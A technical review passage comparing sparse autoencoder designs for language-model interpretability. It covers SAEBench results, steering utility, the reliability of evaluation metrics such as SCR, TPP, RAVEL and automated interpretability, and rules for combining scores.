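Karvonen and colleagues compared seven SAE designs: ReLU, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka and p-annealing. P-annealing starts training with the L1 penalty and gradually changes it to resemble a count of active latents. The dictionaries had about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents, and L0 ranged from 20 to 1,000. They trained the SAEs on activations from one middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and one of Pythia-160M. Every SAE was trained on the same 500 million tokens in the same order, so differences in the data can't explain differences in the scores.

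The eight scores fall into four groups:

| Group | Scores |
|---|---|
| Reconstruction | loss recovered |
| Interpretability | automated interpretability |
| Concept detection | sparse probing, absorption |
| Disentanglement | RAVEL, SCR, TPP, unlearning |

The unlearning score tests whether an SAE can remove knowledge of dangerous biology from the model. Karvonen and colleagues select latents that activate on biology papers but rarely on Wikipedia text, and set them to negative values whenever they activate. They then measure how far the model's accuracy on biology questions falls, counting only settings that leave its accuracy on unrelated subjects almost unchanged.

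Their absorption score also counts partial absorption, by measuring how much of a letter's direction each latent supplies. If the main latent for S supplies 0.4 of the letter's direction on some word and two other latents supply 0.3 each, absorption on that word is 0.6. The original rate would not count this word, because the main latent is active.

### Automated interpretability and sparse probing

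Automated interpretability measures how well a language model can describe a latent in words. For each of 1,000 latents, GPT-4o mini reads text excerpts in which the latent is active, with the activating tokens marked, and writes a short description. It then receives 14 new, unmarked excerpts, four in which the latent is active and ten chosen at random. Using only the description, it predicts which excerpts activate the latent, and the score is the share of correct predictions.

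The score has a high baseline. If none of the random excerpts activates the latent, a judge that always answers "inactive" is right on 10 of the 14 excerpts, or 71%, so a score of 0.85 is only about halfway from that baseline to a perfect score. The test can also miss absorption. A latent for words starting with S that fails on "short" would still score well, because few random excerpts contain that word.

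Sparse probing measures whether a few latents are enough to recognise a labelled concept. The method has three steps:

1. Average each latent's value over every text, then compare texts that have the concept with texts that don't.
2. Keep the k latents with the largest difference between the two groups.
3. Train a simple classifier on those latents and measure its accuracy on new texts.

Karvonen and colleagues use 35 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising a text's language or its writer's profession, and concentrate on k = 1, where the score is based on a single latent. This score depends on concept completeness. If a dictionary divides French text among ten latents, the best of them will miss most of it. The score measures disentanglement less well, because a latent for French that is also active on DNA sequences scores just as well if the labelled texts contain no DNA.

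In sparse probing, all the SAEs did better than a classifier that reads a single entry of the raw activation, which was right 65% of the time. However, the SAEs' scores were close together, so the test did little to distinguish them.

### Fidelity is a poor guide to the other scores

At an L0 below 100, BatchTopK recovered the most loss, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, p-annealing and ReLU. Between 100 and 500, the first five were nearly equal. A researcher choosing by fidelity would pick BatchTopK at low L0 and have little reason to consider Matryoshka.

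Matryoshka does better on most of the other scores. Among the widest dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B, it did best on absorption, sparse probing, RAVEL, SCR and TPP when L0 was between 40 and 200. Karvonen and colleagues report a margin of 30% to 40% over the other designs on SCR and absorption. Above an L0 of 200, Matryoshka often had no advantage. The ranking of other designs also depends on the score. For example, p-annealing consistently had less absorption than Gated SAEs but recovered less loss.

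A large deficit in fidelity can still be a warning sign. ReLU SAEs recovered the least loss and also did worst on absorption, RAVEL, SCR and TPP. A small lead in fidelity, however, is little evidence of better results on other scores. Matryoshka's wins on SCR and TPP, two of its five, are also weaker evidence than they were in 2025, because Chanin has since judged both metrics too unreliable to use.

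On artificial data, where the true directions are known, the SAEs with the best reconstruction also differed from those that did best on measures of quality. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), Matching Pursuit SAEs had the best reconstruction, while Matryoshka SAEs did best on quality. Matching Pursuit SAEs choose latents one at a time, each to explain what the earlier ones left over. The artificial data contain parent and child concepts, which Matryoshka SAEs are designed to handle, so this test may favour Matryoshka SAEs more than real activations would.

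Fidelity can be more informative in narrower comparisons. *MedSAE* (2025) trained SAEs on MedCLIP, a model of medical images and reports, and found that SAEs with better reconstruction tended to have latents more closely tied to a single class. The relation reversed at very low L0, where latents became less specific again.

### Width and L0 move the scores in different directions

Widening a dictionary from 4,000 to 65,000 latents generally raised loss recovered and automated interpretability scores for every design. Wider dictionaries also had more absorption, though only slightly more for Matryoshka, and lower SCR for most designs. Public JumpReLU SAEs for Gemma models, with up to a million latents, followed the same pattern, and their TPP scores also fell.

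Karvonen and colleagues think feature splitting explains why automated interpretability rises while SCR falls. When one broad latent becomes several narrow ones, each is easier to describe, but a researcher has to find all of them to remove the concept. Matryoshka SAEs keep some broad latents because their smallest nested dictionary has no room for many narrow ones.

Most designs did worse on SCR at greater width, even when Karvonen and colleagues varied the number of latents set to zero from 5 to 500. The exceptions were Matryoshka and ReLU, though ReLU started from a very low score. Varying the number tested a simpler explanation for the decline, that a fixed number of latents, such as 20, is a smaller share of a wider dictionary. Training may also matter, since all widths used the same number of training tokens and a wide dictionary may need more.

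The best L0 also depended on the score:

| Score | Effect of greater width, most designs | Best L0 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | better | high |
| Automated interpretability | better | low |
| Absorption | worse | high |
| Sparse probing | mixed | moderate |
| SCR | worse | moderate |
| TPP | worse in the public Gemma SAEs | above 400 |
| RAVEL | – | above 400 |

Karvonen and colleagues suggest an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise. Few of the individual scores are best in that range, and a higher L0 works better for changing one fact without disturbing others. The range is also below the L0 of about 200 at which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the least mixing in SAEs for Gemma-2-2B.

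TPP and RAVEL scores were best at high L0 values, which surprised Karvonen and colleagues, who had expected the usual range of 20 to 200 to work best. They suggest that each active latent in a very sparse SAE has to represent several concepts, which is consistent with the blending that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found at low L0. This doesn't explain why SCR, a close relative of TPP, has its best scores at a much lower L0.

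### How far the pattern extends

In Pythia-160M, loss recovered behaved much as it did in Gemma-2-2B, but the scores based on labelled concepts did not, and Matryoshka had no advantage on SCR. Karvonen and colleagues attribute this to the model's size, because a small model may represent professions or spelling only weakly, and a dictionary can't separate concepts that the model barely represents. They based their main conclusions on Gemma-2-2B for this reason. Their explanation is plausible, but the main comparison included only two models, so the difference could also come from the layer or the model family. The strongest evidence for Matryoshka comes from one layer of one model.

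A hidden difference between SAEs can easily produce a false relation between scores, as happened in the benchmark's first release, in December 2024. ReLU SAEs had less absorption than newer designs in that release, and Karvonen and colleagues concluded that the field had made absorption worse by pursuing fidelity. After they improved the training of their ReLU SAEs, those SAEs had the most absorption of all. The earlier ones had many dead latents, which probably explains their low scores, since a latent that never activates can't absorb anything.

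In another test, Karvonen and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on Pythia-1B and on a copy with random weights, which has no learned concepts. The SAEs for the trained model scored much higher on sparse probing and SCR, but only slightly higher on automated interpretability and lower on TPP. A good automated interpretability score was therefore weak evidence that a latent reflects something the model has learned, as in Gerasimov and colleagues' experiment with a random GPT-2. The TPP result is harder to interpret because probes on the random model are less accurate to begin with.

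Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that the labelled concepts cover only a small fraction of each dictionary's latents. The eight scores also leave out stability across training runs. This matters for the ranking because Song and colleagues found Matryoshka SAEs markedly less consistent between runs than BatchTopK SAEs. A benchmark that included stability could still favour Matryoshka SAEs, but choosing them would mean giving up some stability as well as a little fidelity.

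### Does an interpretable dictionary steer better?

Researchers often use SAE latents to steer a model, assuming that a latent with a clear meaning will have a clear effect. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* They trained 90 SAEs with 16,384 latents each, using five designs, six L0 values from about 50 to 820, and three models (Gemma-2-2B, Qwen-2.5-3B and Gemma-2-9B).

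They measured interpretability with SAEBench's automated score, averaged over 100 latents per SAE. To measure steering, they added each latent's direction to the activation while the model answered ordinary instructions. GPT-4o mini rated each answer from 0 to 2 for how well it included the latent's concept, how relevant it was to the instruction and how fluent it was. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

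steering score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

C, I and F are the ratings for concept, instruction and fluency. If any rating is 0, the score is 0, so an answer that mentions cake in every sentence still scores 0 if it ignores the instruction. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5. Wang and colleagues tried six steering strengths on five instructions, then used the best strength to compute the score on five other instructions.

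They compared the two scores with Kendall's tau-b, which depends only on how the SAEs rank. Suppose three SAEs have these scores:

| SAE | Interpretability | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.84 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.88 | 0.15 |

B and C each beat A on both scores, so two of the three pairs agree. C beats B on interpretability but not on steering, so the third pair disagrees. Tau-b is therefore (2 − 1) / 3, or 0.33. It is 1 if all pairs agree, −1 if all disagree, and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

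The "b" in tau-b refers to a correction for ties. If B and C both had a steering score of 0.20, their pair would count as neither agreement nor disagreement. The divisor would then be the square root of 3 × 2, because three pairs differ in interpretability and two in steering, and tau-b would be 2 / √6, or 0.82.

Across all 90 SAEs, tau-b between interpretability and steering was 0.298, with a 95% interval from 0.159 to 0.419. If there were no ties, the more interpretable SAE would also steer better in about 65% of the 4,005 pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

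The association was strongest among the sparsest SAEs:

| L0 | Tau-b | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| about 50 | 0.54 | 0.16 to 0.87 |
| about 80 | 0.35 | 0.00 to 0.63 |
| about 160 | 0.18 | −0.25 to 0.55 |
| about 320 | 0.18 | −0.16 to 0.52 |
| about 520 | −0.22 | −0.59 to 0.16 |
| about 820 | −0.05 | −0.44 to 0.38 |

These intervals come from the conference version of *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* (2026). The 2025 version's intervals for these groups show the range expected from chance alone, not the uncertainty of each estimate. Each group has only 15 SAEs, so the uncertainty is large, and only the result at an L0 of 50 is clearly different from zero. There is no clear association at high L0, but the data don't rule out a moderate one.

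Even the overall figure may be too high, because both scores depend on the same description of the latent. The description is written for the interpretability test, and GPT-4o mini then checks the steered text for the concept it describes. A wrong description can therefore lower both scores, so poor descriptions could produce some association by themselves.

Automated interpretability depends on the encoder and steering depends on the decoder, so a weak association between them is unsurprising. The same mismatch may explain the side effects in Mueller and colleagues' experiments.

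### After selecting the latents that steer

Most latents steered poorly, with average steering scores between 0.13 and 0.17 out of 2, depending on the model. Wang and colleagues therefore looked for latents that strongly affected the model's predictions. They amplified one latent at a time on the neutral opening "From my experience," and measured the change in the log-probability of the most likely next word. Keeping only the latents that changed it most, in either direction, raised the average steering score to between 0.29 and 0.40.

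The association with interpretability then disappeared (tau-b of −0.069, interval from −0.20 to 0.07). But the 2025 version compares interpretability with the percentage gain in steering, not with the steering score after selection. If one SAE improves from 0.10 to 0.30 and another from 0.20 to 0.40, the second is better both before and after, but its gain is only 100%, compared with 200% for the first. Interpretable SAEs started out slightly better at steering, so their percentage gains could be lower even if they remained better. The 2026 version describes a comparison with the steering score itself and again reports a tau-b of about zero, which is better evidence that the association disappears.

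Either way, the result is about whole dictionaries. The interpretability score averages 100 latents, while selection may keep only a few of them. The study therefore can't show whether the latents that steer best are easy or hard to describe, which would require comparing the two scores for each latent.

### When sparsity drives both scores

Automated interpretability tends to be higher at low L0. If steering also works better at low L0, the two scores will be correlated across a collection of SAEs even if neither affects the other. In this invented example, L0 is a confounder, a third quantity that influences both scores:

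| SAE | L0 | Interpretability | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0.86 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 50 | 0.87 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 50 | 0.88 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 500 | 0.78 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 500 | 0.79 | 0.10 |
| 6 | 500 | 0.80 | 0.09 |

Among SAEs with the same L0, the more interpretable one always steers worse, so tau-b is −1 within each group. But in all nine pairs with different L0 values, the more interpretable SAE steers better. The six pairs within the groups are the only ones that disagree, so tau-b over all six SAEs is (9 − 6) / 15, or 0.2. A researcher who saw only this figure might try to improve steering by making latents more interpretable at a fixed L0, which would make steering worse.

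To control for sparsity, Wang and colleagues compared SAEs with similar L0. The average tau-b over the six groups was 0.165, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.36. This is lower than the 0.298 for all SAEs, as expected if sparsity explained part of the association, but the interval includes both 0.298 and zero.

Each of those groups also mixes three language models. If SAEs for Qwen were both easier to describe and easier to steer, the language model would be a confounder too. Comparing SAEs for one model at a time gave values of 0.22, 0.46 and 0.31, but those groups mix all six L0 values. Holding the language model and L0 constant would leave five SAEs per group, too few for a useful estimate without more training runs.

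Holding L0 constant can also remove a real effect. Suppose a lower L0 gives latents clearer meanings, and clearer meanings make them better for steering. Interpretability would then matter for steering, but the matched analysis would miss much of the evidence because it doesn't compare different L0 values. The correlation alone can't distinguish this case from one in which sparsity improves the two scores separately. Researchers would need to change interpretability another way, such as by using a different training penalty at the same L0, and check whether steering changes with it.

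Confounding can even determine whether two scores correlate positively or negatively. In SAEBench, loss recovered and automated interpretability both rise with width, but they move in opposite directions as L0 rises. The two scores would therefore correlate positively across SAEs that differ mainly in width and negatively across SAEs that differ mainly in L0. Neither correlation would show how fidelity and interpretability relate in general. The range of SAEs also matters, since Chanin found that the rankings from different scores agreed moderately for very different SAEs and hardly at all for similar ones.

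A correlation between sparsity and the other scores can help someone choose among existing SAEs, whatever its cause, provided those SAEs resemble the ones in the study. It is much weaker evidence for someone designing a new SAE, because the correlation may not hold for the new design.

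## How reliable the scores themselves are

SAEBench compares SAEs as if each score were a fixed property of the SAE. Chanin, a co-author of SAEBench, audited six of its tests: two versions of sparse probing, automated interpretability, RAVEL, SCR and TPP. Chanin checked whether a score stays the same when someone repeats the test, whether it improves as an SAE trains, and whether better dictionaries get better scores on artificial data. The audit left out absorption and unlearning, so their reliability remains untested.

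### Scoring one dictionary five times

A score can vary even if the SAE doesn't change, because the tests choose texts, latents and the probes' starting weights at random. Chanin ran each test five times, with different seeds, on one public SAE for Gemma-2-2B with about 65,000 latents. In the table, variation is the standard deviation divided by the mean:

| Score | Mean | Standard deviation | Variation | Smallest reliable difference |
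|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL, average of cause and isolation | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| Sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.2% | 0.008 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.5% | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 1.2% | 0.035 |
| RAVEL, cause only | 0.676 | 0.019 | 2.8% | 0.075 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.008 | 4.4% | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.021 | 23% | 0.083 |
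| TPP, 10 latents | 0.025 | 0.010 | 39% | 0.039 |

Sae-probes is a newer version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of 5.

The last column applies when a researcher scores two SAEs once each. Both scores contain noise with standard deviation s, so their difference has a standard deviation of √2 × s. Five runs give only a rough estimate of s. To allow for this, Chanin uses a 95% limit of 2.78 standard deviations instead of the usual 1.96:

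smallest reliable difference = 2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93 s

For TPP with 10 latents, this difference is larger than the score itself. A second SAE would have to score more than two and a half times as high before anyone could call it better. Repeating the test helps. By Chanin's formula, the multiplier falls from 3.93 to about 2.3 with three runs per SAE and 1.5 with five. (The audit gives 1.6 and 1.0, which don't follow from the formula.)

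RAVEL's cause and isolation scores are much noisier than their average. Each has a standard deviation of nearly 0.02, so their errors must almost cancel. In a run where the trained mask changes more of the target attributes, it presumably also disturbs more of the others. The average is repeatable, but a researcher who cares mainly about side effects would need a difference of about 0.07 in the isolation score to distinguish it from noise.

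These thresholds cover only the noise from scoring, and retraining an SAE adds more. Korznikov and colleagues report a standard deviation of 0.049 for RAVEL over three seeds of a BatchTopK SAE on the same layer of the same model, far above the 0.001 in the table. A difference of 0.004 may therefore be enough to distinguish two particular SAEs, but not to show that one design is better than the other.

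### Following the scores through training

Chanin then trained four SAEs, two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka, on 1.5 billion tokens each and scored them at 28 points during training. Reconstruction, both kinds of sparse probing, automated interpretability and the RAVEL average all improved. TPP rose for all four SAEs when the test zeroed 10 latents, but fell for all four when it zeroed 50 or more. SCR with 10 latents fell for both BatchTopK SAEs, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens.

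Chanin takes a falling score as a sign that the metric responds to something other than quality, but SCR and TPP should also fall if training makes latents narrower and so spreads each concept over more of them. Telling these explanations apart requires data for which the right answer is known.

These four SAEs were very different, which should make them easy to tell apart. The differences between their squared errors were 14 times as large as the fluctuations between checkpoints. The ratio was between 5 and 7 for sae-probes and only 1.8 for automated interpretability. The automated interpretability score hardly changes when someone repeats it on one SAE, but that is of little use for comparing SAEs if they all get nearly the same score.

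A second experiment compared four Matryoshka SAEs that differed only in how many nested dictionaries each training step used. Most research on new designs also compares similar SAEs. Chanin trained each variant from three seeds and split the variance of each of 34 metrics into the shares due to the variant, the seed and changes between checkpoints. In simulations with pure noise, the variant's share exceeded 20% in fewer than one in a thousand trials. Among the real metrics, only seven exceeded 20%.

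Those seven metrics represent fewer than seven separate findings, because three are closely related measures of reconstruction and two are sae-probes at different settings. The other two are the share of latents that are not dead and the RAVEL average. For nine of the 34 metrics, including SCR and TPP with 10 latents, each seed produced a different winner. If winners were chosen at random, that would happen for about 13.

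A metric may fail to separate the variants because it is too noisy or because the variants are about equally good. The variants did differ in reconstruction, where the same one came first for every seed. Under either explanation, the winner on most metrics would have depended largely on luck if each variant had been trained only once.

Chanin also compared how the metrics ranked the SAEs. The average rank correlation between pairs of metrics was 0.44 for the four very different SAEs and 0.08 for the four similar ones. The low agreement more likely reflects noise than metrics that each accurately measure a different property, since even sparse probing with one latent and with ten latents ranked the similar SAEs in partly opposite order, with a correlation of −0.4.

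### Artificial data with known directions

For SAEs of known quality, Chanin used *SynthSAEBench*, which generates artificial activations as follows:

1. Draw 16,384 random directions in a space with 768 dimensions, one for each artificial concept, and push them slightly apart.
2. For each activation, draw a random number for every concept, with weak correlations between the numbers. A concept is present if its number exceeds a threshold. The thresholds make a few concepts common and most of them rare.
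3. Arrange 10,880 of the concepts in 128 trees, in which each parent has four children. Remove any child whose parent is absent, and keep at most one child of the same parent.
4. Give each remaining concept a size, and make a child larger when its parent is larger.
5. Multiply each direction by its concept's size, and add up the results and a constant offset.

On average, 34 concepts are present at once. The recommended SAE has only 4,096 latents, because a dictionary for a real model probably has fewer latents than the model has concepts.

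The first of the two main quality scores tests the decoder. It pairs the latents' directions with the true ones and averages the similarities, whereas PW-MCC pairs them with the directions from a second dictionary. The second score tests the encoder by treating each latent as a detector for the concept that best matches it and computing the F1 score. If a concept is present in 100 examples, and its latent is active on 90 of those and 30 others, the latent detects 90% of the cases and is correct on 75% of the examples where it is active, so its F1 is 0.82.

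Matryoshka SAEs did best, with an average F1 of about 0.88. Probes trained with labels averaged 0.97 on the 4,096 most common concepts, so the activations contain information that the SAEs fail to separate. The benchmark also shows that reconstruction can improve while the dictionary gets worse. When the same concepts had to share fewer dimensions, most SAE designs explained less of the variance, while Matching Pursuit SAEs explained more, even though their directions matched the true ones less well and their F1 fell.

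For the audit, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on this data, using five designs at seven sparsity levels, and rebuilt sparse probing, SCR and TPP with the artificial concepts as labels. A useful metric should rank the SAEs roughly as the quality scores do. These are the rank correlations with the decoder score:

| Test | Fewest latents | More latents | Most latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing (1, 4 and 16 latents) | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
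| TPP (10, 100 and 500 latents) | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| SCR (10, 100 and 500 latents) | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) scores computed with 10 latents were unrelated to quality for the concepts that the sparse autoencoders (SAEs) had room to learn. For rarer concepts that the SAEs had no room to learn, the correlation was 0.42, though a good metric should show no relation there. Chanin suspects that TPP scores are affected by some mixing of concepts.

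Chanin also included a perfect dictionary, with 4,096 of the true directions and exactly correct values. With 10 latents set to zero, it had a lower SCR score than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. One possible reason is that a perfect dictionary needs only one or two latents for the unwanted concept, so the test also sets eight or nine others to zero, and the probe may need some of them. This would also explain why SCR tends to give better dictionaries lower scores when it removes hundreds of latents.

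The case against SCR is weaker when it removes few latents. With 20 latents removed, the number Karvonen and colleagues focused on, its correlation with quality was still positive. On altered versions of the artificial data, the correlation at 10 latents ranged from −0.10 to 0.90, but each value comes from only five trained SAEs. Chanin advises against using either SCR or TPP, and the evidence against TPP is strong. SCR may still pick up large differences, but a researcher can't tell in advance whether it will work on a given model.

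A design that succeeds on *SynthSAEBench* may still fail on a language model. Every concept in the benchmark's data has a fixed direction, which may not be true in a real model, and nobody knows how many concepts a real model has or how they depend on one another. Failure on the benchmark is more informative, because a design that fails even when every concept has a fixed direction is unlikely to do better on a real model.

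The ranking also depends on how researchers build the data. In the experiment by Korznikov and colleagues with 3,200 independent directions, TopK recovered by far the most, and Matryoshka was among the three designs that did poorly. When they made all directions equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them and BatchTopK recovered only three directions. But TopK had no such advantage on real activations, so they attribute its success to the simplified data.

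Automated interpretability and RAVEL need real language, so Chanin tested them by damaging a real SAE. He shuffled the decoder, which gave each latent another latent's direction but left its values unchanged. The RAVEL average fell from 0.70 to 0.29, and SCR fell from 0.21 to zero. Sparse probing and automated interpretability barely changed, because neither uses the decoder. Chanin found sae-probes the most reliable of the tests, but it can't show whether a latent's direction is useful for steering.

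### Random baselines

Another way to check a test is to give it a dictionary that has learned little. Korznikov and colleagues trained three restricted versions of several SAE designs. Two of these are the SAEs with random or nearly random directions from their reconstruction test: the frozen decoder, and the soft-frozen decoder, whose directions must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to their starting points. In the third, the frozen encoder, the encoder's weights stay random while the activation thresholds and the decoder learn. These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active latents on Gemma-2-2B:

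| SAE | Variance explained | Sparse probing, 1 latent | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues say that the baselines match trained SAEs, citing baseline scores of 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for RAVEL. The two baseline scores come from different baselines, and neither baseline does well on both tests. Across several layers, designs and models, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for sparse probing and 20 of 30 for RAVEL. The remaining comparisons used only three seeds each, so they don't show that the baselines and trained SAEs perform equally well.

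The soft-frozen decoder is also much less random than it sounds. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to a concept at right angles to that point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. The nearest of 73,728 random directions would typically have a similarity of only about 0.10 to the concept. Korznikov and colleagues are right that such latents will almost never line up closely with a true concept, but partial alignment may be enough for RAVEL. When they froze the directions completely, the RAVEL score fell to 0.55, not far above the 0.5 that a mask can get by copying nothing. RAVEL can therefore detect whether the directions have learned anything, at least in this layer. In a later layer, even the fully trained SAEs scored only about 0.51, so the comparison there is not very informative.

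The result for sparse probing is harder to dismiss. A random encoder was right 64% of the time, about as often as a single entry of the raw activation in SAEBench, and training raised its accuracy by only eight percentage points. Korznikov and colleagues point out that some latents in such a large dictionary will track a concept by chance. A sparse probing score therefore needs to be compared with a random baseline of the same size.

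Automated interpretability scores differed even less between the versions. Latents with soft-frozen directions averaged 0.88, and fully trained ones averaged 0.90. But the encoders of the soft-frozen latents were still trained, and the encoder alone determines when a latent is active. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of the latents scored above 0.7.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomized the weights of the language model instead of those of the SAE. They trained SAEs on the activations of these random transformers (the type of network behind most language models) and found that the latents were about as interpretable as those from trained models. Other quality scores were also broadly similar. A later version, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, limits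 the claim to "many settings" and presents it as a claim about the metrics.

A contributor to the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* summarised replies from Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and other researchers, who accepted the results but thought the interpretability scoring method partly explained them. The contributor also wasn't surprised that SAEs learn features of the data rather than of the model. Even a random transformer responds differently to different words, so a latent can track a particular word and be easy to describe without reflecting anything the model has learned. In SAEBench's test with a random model, automated interpretability likewise separated the random model from the trained one less clearly than sparse probing did.

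### Choices within automated interpretability

Automated interpretability also depends on decisions that papers often treat as details, such as which texts to use and which language model writes the descriptions. To measure their influence, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored about 250 latents per experiment from SAEs for Pythia-160M and the larger Apertus-8B. They changed one decision at a time and calculated how much of the variation in scores came from lasting differences between latents:

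ICC = variance between latents / (variance between latents + variance within a latent)

If the variance in scores between latents is 0.03 and rescoring the same latent adds a variance of 0.01, the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is 0.75. Van der Ben and colleagues call that value good and values below 0.5 poor.

They tested four ways of scoring a description, two of which are shown in the table. Detection works much like SAEBench's test. In simulation, a language model predicts how active the latent is on each token.

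| What changed | Detection, Pythia | Detection, Apertus | Simulation, Pythia | Simulation, Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice of texts from one collection | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| The collection of texts | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| The model that writes the description | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| The wording of the description | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.93 |

Rewording a description changed the ranking of latents little, but drawing new texts from the same collection changed it almost completely. The ten highest-scoring latents from one draw overlapped with the ten from another about as much as chance would predict. A researcher who picks latents for steering by their scores could therefore get a different set each time. Some change between collections is legitimate, because a latent for programming code may rarely activate on encyclopaedia text. That can't explain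 the low agreement between scores from two general collections of web text.

The variation in Chanin's audit was only 0.5%, but that is for an average over 1,000 latents. If rescoring changes a single latent's score by about 0.1, it changes the average of 1,000 by only about 0.1/√1000, or 0.003, which is close to the audit's standard deviation of 0.004. A dictionary's average can thus be repeatable even if the scores of its individual latents are mostly noise.

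The average score is repeatable only while the procedure stays the same. On Pythia, the average simulation score ranged from 0.57 to 0.71 over four collections of texts. Van der Ben and colleagues scored BatchTopK, Matryoshka and standard SAEs to compare the effects of the procedure with the effect of the SAE design. For simulation on Pythia, the random choice of texts accounted for 59% of the variance and the design for less than 7%. For detection on Apertus, the collection accounted for 50% and the design for 11%, its highest share on any score. A gap between the scores in two papers could therefore come entirely from their procedures. The design's small share doesn't prove that the scores miss real differences, because the three designs may be about equally interpretable.

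### Which conclusions about disentanglement survive

Karvonen and colleagues based their conclusions about disentanglement on several scores, so discarding SCR and TPP weakens some of them more than others:

| Conclusion from SAEBench | Support from SCR and TPP | Support that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka SAEs separate concepts best at an L0 of 40 to 200 | both | RAVEL, absorption and, weakly, sparse probing |
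| ReLU SAEs separate concepts worst | both | RAVEL and absorption |
| Wider dictionaries separate concepts less well | SCR, and TPP for public SAEs | absorption |
| A moderate L0 is best for removing an unwanted concept | SCR | none |
| An L0 above 400 is best for changing one concept without disturbing others | TPP | RAVEL |

The case for Matryoshka SAEs is weaker but still reasonable. Their win on sparse probing adds little, because the SAEs' scores were close together and the test is fairly noisy when it uses one latent. RAVEL scores are repeatable on a fixed SAE, but they vary considerably with the training seed, and nobody has checked them against known concepts. The absorption results are the best support. The audit didn't cover absorption, but Jin and colleagues also found much less of it in Matryoshka than in BatchTopK SAEs over five training runs. They tested it only for first letters.

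The same applies to C2R, the training penalty that Jin and colleagues proposed. The finding that it reduces absorption still holds. Its gain of 0.018 on TPP is below Chanin's threshold for a single comparison, if Jin and colleagues set 10 or 20 latents to zero. Its gain of 0.070 on SCR is above the threshold, but SCR may not measure quality. Without these two scores, there is little evidence that C2R improves disentanglement beyond reducing absorption, since its RAVEL score was about the same as plain BatchTopK's.

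Doubts about the scores' reliability most weaken the claim that width harms disentanglement. If the decline in SCR comes from feature splitting, as Karvonen and colleagues think, it needn't mean that wider dictionaries mix concepts. Absorption is then the main evidence against width, and that evidence is weak for Matryoshka SAEs.

The suggested L0 of 50 to 150 also has less support without SCR, which favoured a moderate L0. The main remaining scores that favour one are sparse probing and automated interpretability, and neither tests the decoder. RAVEL and absorption both favour a higher L0.

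## One combined score or several separate ones

Even the scores that hold up under scrutiny conflict. Matryoshka SAEs have little absorption but vary a lot between training runs, and SAEs score best on RAVEL at a higher L0 than on automated interpretability. A researcher who has to keep one dictionary must either combine the scores with a formula or judge them separately.

### Ways of combining scores

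In this invented example, three dictionaries have scores from 0 to 1 on each property, and higher is better:

| | Sparsity | Disentanglement | Faithfulness | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

The winner depends on the rule:

| Rule | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 0.625 | 0.600 | 0.575 | A |
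| Mean with stability weighted four times | 0.486 | 0.600 | 0.629 | C |
| Harmonic mean | 0.497 | 0.600 | 0.564 | B |
| Minimum | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | B |
| Average rank (lower is better) | 2.00 | 1.88 | 2.13 | B |
| Pareto frontier | on it | on it | on it | none |

A weighted mean lets a high score on one measure fully offset a low score on another. With equal weights, A's lead of 0.3 over B on sparsity cancels its deficit of 0.3 on stability, which makes sense only if a tenth of a point matters equally on every measure. A ranks first if stability has less than 1.33 times the weight of each other measure, B ranks first if it has between 1.33 and 2 times the weight, and C ranks first if it has more than twice the weight.

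Rescaling the scores implicitly changes their weights. One common method rescales each score so that the worst candidate gets 0 and the best gets 1. This turns B's lead of 0.2 over A on disentanglement into 1, but A's lead of 0.3 on sparsity into 0.75. A and B then tie with a mean of 0.5.

The harmonic mean is the number of scores divided by the sum of their reciprocals. A low score has a large reciprocal, so high scores elsewhere only partly offset it. Raising A's sparsity and faithfulness to a perfect 1 would lift its harmonic mean only from 0.50 to 0.51, while raising its stability from 0.3 to 0.5 would lift it to 0.595. The harmonic mean penalizes failures properly only if they score close to zero. A mask that disentangles nothing gets about 0.5 on RAVEL, so the harmonic mean would hardly penalize it unless the researcher subtracted that baseline first. Circuit faithfulness can even be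 negative, in which case the harmonic mean can't be interpreted sensibly.

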